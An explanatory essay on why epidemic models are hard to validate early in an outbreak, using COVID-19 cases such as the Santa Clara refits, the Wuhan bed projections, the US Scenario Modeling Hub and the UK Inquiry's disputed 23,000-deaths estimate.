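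Other systems use language models to manage forecasting. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that weighs the evidence about an outbreak, chooses from a pool of forecasting models and writes a report. In a test on an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it used 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four weeks and detected the rise in cases before the official notice. A test on one past outbreak doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm.

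## Why models are hard to validate early in an outbreak

In mid-March 2020, most European and American modellers had a few weeks of rising local counts and no local peak or decline to test a model on. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Childs, Kain and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of Santa Clara County, California, that the team started building on 13 March, four days after the county reported its first death. By summer, the forecast hubs could compare models over many weeks and dozens of places.

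### Obstacles in the first weeks

Testing a model on N regions of a country provides fewer than N independent tests. Regions share the same virus, the same news and often the same rules, so a model that is wrong about one tends to be wrong about the others in the same direction. If the errors in any two regions have a correlation of ρ, the N regions provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent regions. With a correlation of 0.6, ten regions provide as much information as about 1.6 independent ones.

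The data that modellers test against may also be wrong. Wood and colleagues scaled England's recorded cases so that they matched the Office for National Statistics infection survey in the middle of the pandemic, and found that the two series diverged before and after. They also point to a study that estimated R from recorded cases and found that 12 of 13 measures reduced transmission, while contact tracing appeared to increase it, probably because tracers found more cases.

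Even the death toll depends on the measure used. By the end of 2022, about 212,000 UK death certificates had mentioned COVID-19. The Office for National Statistics put excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, at about 167,000. Wood and colleagues allowed for the ageing of the population and estimated about 95,000. A projection of 160,000 deaths would be 25% too low by the first measure, 4% too low by the second and 68% too high by the third. Modellers therefore need to say in advance which total they are projecting.

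Deaths also trail infections by about three weeks, so death counts come too late to guide the decision, and the rules keep changing in the meantime. Between 13 and 24 March 2020, England went from asking people with symptoms to isolate to ordering everyone to stay at home. That change took less time than the typical interval between infection and death, so each day's deaths reflected more than one policy.

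### Projections that change the outcome

An epidemic projection, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* (Grieve, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Belgium, where projections of hospital admissions influenced the timing of restrictions. The restrictions then kept admissions below the numbers projected without them.

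Sometimes no published forecast can come true, because governments respond to it. Suppose a region will have 1,000 admissions next month if restaurants stay open and 400 if they close, and the government closes them whenever the forecast exceeds 500. Any forecast above 500 then results in 400 admissions, and any forecast of 500 or less results in 1,000.

If the government's response increases gradually with the forecast, modellers can allow for it. Suppose a forecast of f leads to an outcome of 1,000 − 0.6f. A forecast of 625 then comes true, but modellers can work out that figure only if they know how the government will respond. It is simpler to publish both conditional forecasts, 1,000 without closures and 400 with them, although modellers can check only one against what happens.

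The untested figure is often the alarming one. Suppose a model projects 80,000 deaths in a country of 10 million if the government does nothing. The government imposes restrictions and 8,000 people die. Let U be the number who would have died without restrictions and e the share of those deaths that the restrictions prevented. Then

$$8{,}000 = U(1-e)$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different explanations satisfy it:

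| | Projection correct | Virus less deadly than assumed | People cautious without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Share infected if the government does nothing | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Deaths if the government does nothing | 80,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of deaths the restrictions prevented | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Actual deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share actually infected | 8% | 40% | 8% |

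The low death toll therefore neither confirms nor refutes the projection. An antibody survey could rule out the explanation that the virus was less deadly, which requires 40% of people to have been infected. But to find out whether people would have been cautious without orders, researchers would need evidence from a similar place that imposed restrictions later or imposed fewer of them. The do-nothing figure in *Report 9* is even harder to test, because it also depends on the assumption that nobody would change their behaviour voluntarily.

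Santa Clara County had recorded 2,201 deaths by July 2021, which Childs and colleagues put at 30% of their median projection for an unmitigated epidemic. They conclude from models like theirs that control measures clearly saved many lives. The measures probably did, but this comparison can't show it, because the projected death toll comes from the model. Their 95% interval for the peak number of hospital patients without measures was also very wide, from 760 to 28,927. The actual winter peak was just over 700.

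### Refitting an early model every week

Childs and colleagues ran a more useful test in the main part of their study. They kept the model as they had designed it in spring 2020, including the flaws they had since noticed. They refitted it every week from 1 April to 24 June, using only deaths reported by each refitting date, and compared its forecasts with what happened over the next 14 days.

Childs and colleagues used an SEIR model with extra groups for people without symptoms and for hospital patients. With so few deaths to fit, they estimated only the original transmission rate, its reduction under the stay-at-home order and the number of people exposed at the start. They fixed some of the other inputs and tried 200 combinations of the rest.

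The estimate of R0 stayed between 3 and 4 throughout, but the estimate of R under the stay-at-home order was much less stable. On 15 April the model gave high confidence that R was below 1. A week later, after more deaths, mostly in long-term care homes, the estimates ranged from 0.76 to 1.34, so the epidemic could have been shrinking or growing. By 27 May the estimate had settled at 0.64, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.71.

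Versions of the model fitted between 22 April and 27 May predicted deaths through June reasonably well, although the earliest had very wide ranges. Then the county relaxed its restrictions. The model assumed that distancing would stay as effective as before, so in June, when its prediction ranges were narrowest, it projected that the epidemic would die out even though recorded cases were rising. By 3 June it could not reproduce even the rise in cases that had already happened.

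Deaths would not have warned modellers, because they stayed fairly flat through July and August even as cases passed 300 a day. This may be because more of the infected were at low risk and care homes had become safer. This is only one model of one county, and Childs and colleagues compared its curves with recorded cases by eye, but it shows that more data can make a model more precise without keeping it accurate.

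### Early projections for Wuhan

The results in *A real-world data validation of the value of early-stage SIR modelling* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) don't support the paper's more favourable conclusion about early models. The researchers estimated a model's inputs from successive stages of Wuhan's epidemic and projected the number of hospital beds needed. Actual need peaked at 37,746 beds on 18 February 2020. The table gives some of their projections for that day, assuming that doctors diagnosed half of all infections.

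| Confirmed cases when the data were collected | Measures 30% effective | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,191 | 851 | 510 | 170 |
| 800–1,600 | 26,786 | 19,133 | 11,480 | 3,827 |
| 1,600–3,200 | 12,995 | 9,282 | 5,569 | 1,856 |
| 3,200–6,400 | 52,764 | 37,689 | 22,613 | 7,538 |
| 6,400–12,800 | 82,278 | 58,770 | 35,262 | 11,754 |

The run with the lowest average error over time projected 22,613 beds, 40% below the real peak. Another run using the same data projected the peak almost exactly but had a larger average error over the whole period. The two runs differ only in the assumed effectiveness of public health measures, a value nobody knew in early February. Varying it across the range that Liu and colleagues tried changes the projection sevenfold. Choosing the best of 32 combinations after seeing the outcome is closer to calibration than to validation.

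The result is also weak evidence about SIR models in general, because in this version a fixed share of the population becomes infected each day, however many people are already infectious. Infections therefore cannot grow exponentially, which helps to explain why the projections from the earliest data were so low. The "real" number of beds is doubtful too. Liu and colleagues calculated it by subtracting deaths and recoveries from confirmed cases, which had jumped less than a week before the peak because the case definition changed.

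### Scoring scenarios that roughly came true

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which opened in December 2020, asked several teams to project the same scenarios over three months to two years. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, each round normally combined two influences, such as vaccination and a new variant. A high and a low value for each gives four scenarios, and at most one of them can come close to what happens.

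In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) scored projections for periods when the assumed conditions roughly matched reality. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. During those periods, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model's, and its prediction intervals contained the outcomes about as often as they should.

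That is good evidence that models can project months ahead when their assumptions hold, but weaker evidence that they can estimate the effect of a policy. Suppose a model projects 50,000 admissions with a booster campaign and 80,000 without one. The campaign goes ahead and 52,000 people are admitted. The first projection was close, but the estimate that the campaign prevented 30,000 admissions remains untested, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. The hub also began a year into the pandemic, when modellers knew far more than in March 2020.

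### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, relied on an untestable comparison of this kind in its November 2025 report on political decisions (Hallett (2025), in *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report*). According to the executive summary, "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

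*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) fitted an SEIR-type model with care homes and hospitals to deaths, admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys in seven English regions. In the model, locking down one week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), or by roughly 10,000 to 33,000 across that interval. A lockdown one week later than the actual date gave 132,800 deaths.

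In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result and that the summary described the wrong comparison. Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the study, had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The paper had not made this clear.

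In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the word was "too definitive" and noted that the main report used more careful language. He said the point about voluntary measures did not change the position, and that the Inquiry's conclusion was based on all the evidence it had heard.

The distinction matters more than he implied in his reply. Suppose infections doubled every four days until the advice of 16 March and halved every ten days after the lockdown of 23 March. Four days is realistic, since Ferguson later estimated a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days for mid-March, in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The table shows how many infections each change would prevent, depending on what happened in the week between the advice and the lockdown.

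| Infections between 16 and 23 March | All measures a week earlier | Only the lockdown a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled every eight days | 70% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Stayed level | 70% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Already halved every ten days | 70% fewer | No difference |

Starting all the measures a week earlier removes a week of fast growth, however well the voluntary measures worked. The benefit of starting only the lockdown a week earlier depends on how well the voluntary measures were working, because compulsory measures replace them for that week.

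*Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) revisits a model by Knock and colleagues, which allowed the trend in transmission to change only on 12 chosen dates, mostly when the government changed the rules. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected two delays, including the average time from symptoms to hospital, for which the original had used the median. In their version, R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown.

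Wood and Wit's version of the model fits some hospital data poorly, and its smooth curves can blur a sudden change. Their more basic objection is that the model uses one quantity for everything that affects contacts, including rules, weather and people's own caution, so it can't isolate the lockdown's effect. They conclude that the model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date.

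UnHerd (2025) went further and called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by an average of about 3%. But the meta-analysis estimated the average effect of lockdowns, while the 23,000 figure is about the timing of a whole package of measures. In the last row of the table, the lockdown adds nothing and acting a week earlier still prevents 70% of infections. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complained that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, and they were right about the wording of the summary.

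A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both the voluntary and the compulsory measures a week earlier, and estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. It is reassuring that the two studies agree on direction, but both assume people would have responded to the measures in the same way then, when fewer had died. If people would have been less cautious, both studies overestimate the reductions. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which a count ending on 1 July leaves out.

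Acting a week earlier would very probably have saved thousands of lives in the first wave, because infections were growing so fast. The evidence does not support attributing 23,000 of them to a mandatory lockdown alone. In its short summary, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. That finding fits this reading better than the 23,000 figure does.

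### How often modellers reported validation

*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (January 2026) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023. Two-thirds of them described their models as useful for policy or for other researchers.

| Practice reported | Share of the 536 studies |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 49.07% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 38.99% |
| Validation | 35.26% |
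| Verification | 13.06% |
| All four, as a systematic framework | 2.24% |
| Code available to download | 40.86% |
| Limitations stated | 65.11% |

The share of studies reporting validation rose from 22.41% in 2020 to 43.36% in 2023. Modellers may have become more careful, but by then they also had far more data to compare their models with. Code sharing, which doesn't require epidemic data, showed no consistent improvement.

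The 35.26% figure probably overstates the share of models that were independently tested, because the reviewers' examples of evaluation include comparing one model with another, and two models can share a mistake. Some teams, though, may have made checks they didn't report. Before a senior researcher settled their disagreements, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 74% of the details they extracted, so small differences between categories mean little.

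Studies that claimed to be useful for policymakers reported validation more often than other studies (41% compared with 24%), but most still did not report it. The studies claiming to be useful for policymakers were slightly less likely than the others to share their code.

The review covers only journal and conference papers, the first published on 20 May 2020, so it leaves out the reports and preprints that governments were reading in March. Publications peaked between July and September 2021, long after the first lockdowns.

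### Checks that are possible in the first weeks

A team can compare its model's growth rate with the latest data within days if the counts are large enough. Suppose a region had 20 deaths last week. If deaths double every five days, about 53 people should die this week, with a likely range of roughly 26 to 80 due to chance. If deaths double every three days, the expected number is 101, so a count near 100 would be strong evidence against five-day doubling. With only five deaths last week, the likely range under five-day doubling is 0 to 27, which includes the 25 expected under three-day doubling.

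Real death counts vary more than this because outbreaks in care homes cause several deaths at once. Changes in reporting can also look like epidemic growth. A model can pass validation with the wrong R0, since very different epidemics can start with the same growth rate.

Modelers can also check a model against data they did not use to calibrate it. In Santa Clara County, recorded cases showed by early June that the model no longer matched the epidemic, even though it still fit the deaths used to calibrate it. Random-sample surveys don't depend on who gets tested, as Grieve and colleagues point out, but they are imprecise while infections are rare.

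Running several models can show that the answer depends on a particular assumption, but not if all the teams share that assumption, such as a doubling time taken from China. Running several models can also take longer than a government can wait. In his statement to the Inquiry, Ferguson said that the British advisory groups sometimes delayed confirming important estimates because they required comparable results from several independent teams. Preparation can shorten the delay. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for collecting and combining model results, which could have allowed the American forecast hub to start earlier.

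Sensitivity analysis needs no new data, so a team can do it before publishing. It shows which uncertain inputs matter most, but it can't reveal a mechanism missing from the model, and it can give false reassurance if the input ranges tested are too narrow. Childs and colleagues tried 200 combinations of inputs but warned that their intervals left out uncertainty in the values they had fixed.

Code review can find programming errors if the team releases the code, but it cannot detect a bad estimate of R0. Reviewers may also finish too late. The CODECHECK certificate for *Report 9* came more than two months after the projections.

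Modellers can also state in advance what would make them withdraw a model. If they withdrew it the first time a daily figure fell outside its 95% interval, they would have a 51% chance of discarding a model with sound intervals within 14 days, assuming that misses are independent. Requiring three misses in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms, but modellers would take longer to withdraw a bad model. In practice misses cluster, for example when a laboratory falls behind, so this rule would still sometimes reject a good model.

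A condition for retiring a model can concern its assumptions as well as its errors. Childs and colleagues could have decided in April that their projections would expire whenever the county changed its stay-at-home order, which would have retired the model before its forecasts failed. Once a government has acted, no such rule helps with a projection that assumed no intervention, because the outcome that could refute it never occurs.

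### What policymakers need from forecasts

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries who had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions, and interviewed 13. Respondents most often reported communicating the projected effect of interventions (65%), the epidemic peak (64%) and the share of people infected (62%). The effect of interventions and the epidemic peak are among the hardest quantities to validate early.

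In high-income countries, 72% of survey respondents valued an explicit presentation of uncertainty, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. The usual graphs may have been hard to use in the two lower-income groups, where 47% said that colleagues did not understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The lower demand is therefore not a reason to leave out the ranges in poorer countries. Modellers can also convey uncertainty without an interval, using a statement such as "hospitals run out of beds in most of our runs". The survey relied on volunteers and their memories, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

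In the interviews, a forecast's credibility depended more on personal trust, working relationships and local relevance than on statistical sophistication. Such trust can help a bad model reach a minister as quickly as a good one. Modellers can reduce this risk by publishing, next to each graph, the date of the data, whether the curve is a forecast or a scenario, which inputs they fixed, which checks they have made and what would lead them to withdraw the curve. Childs and colleagues also want modellers to announce and document every correction, so that nobody keeps using an outdated version.
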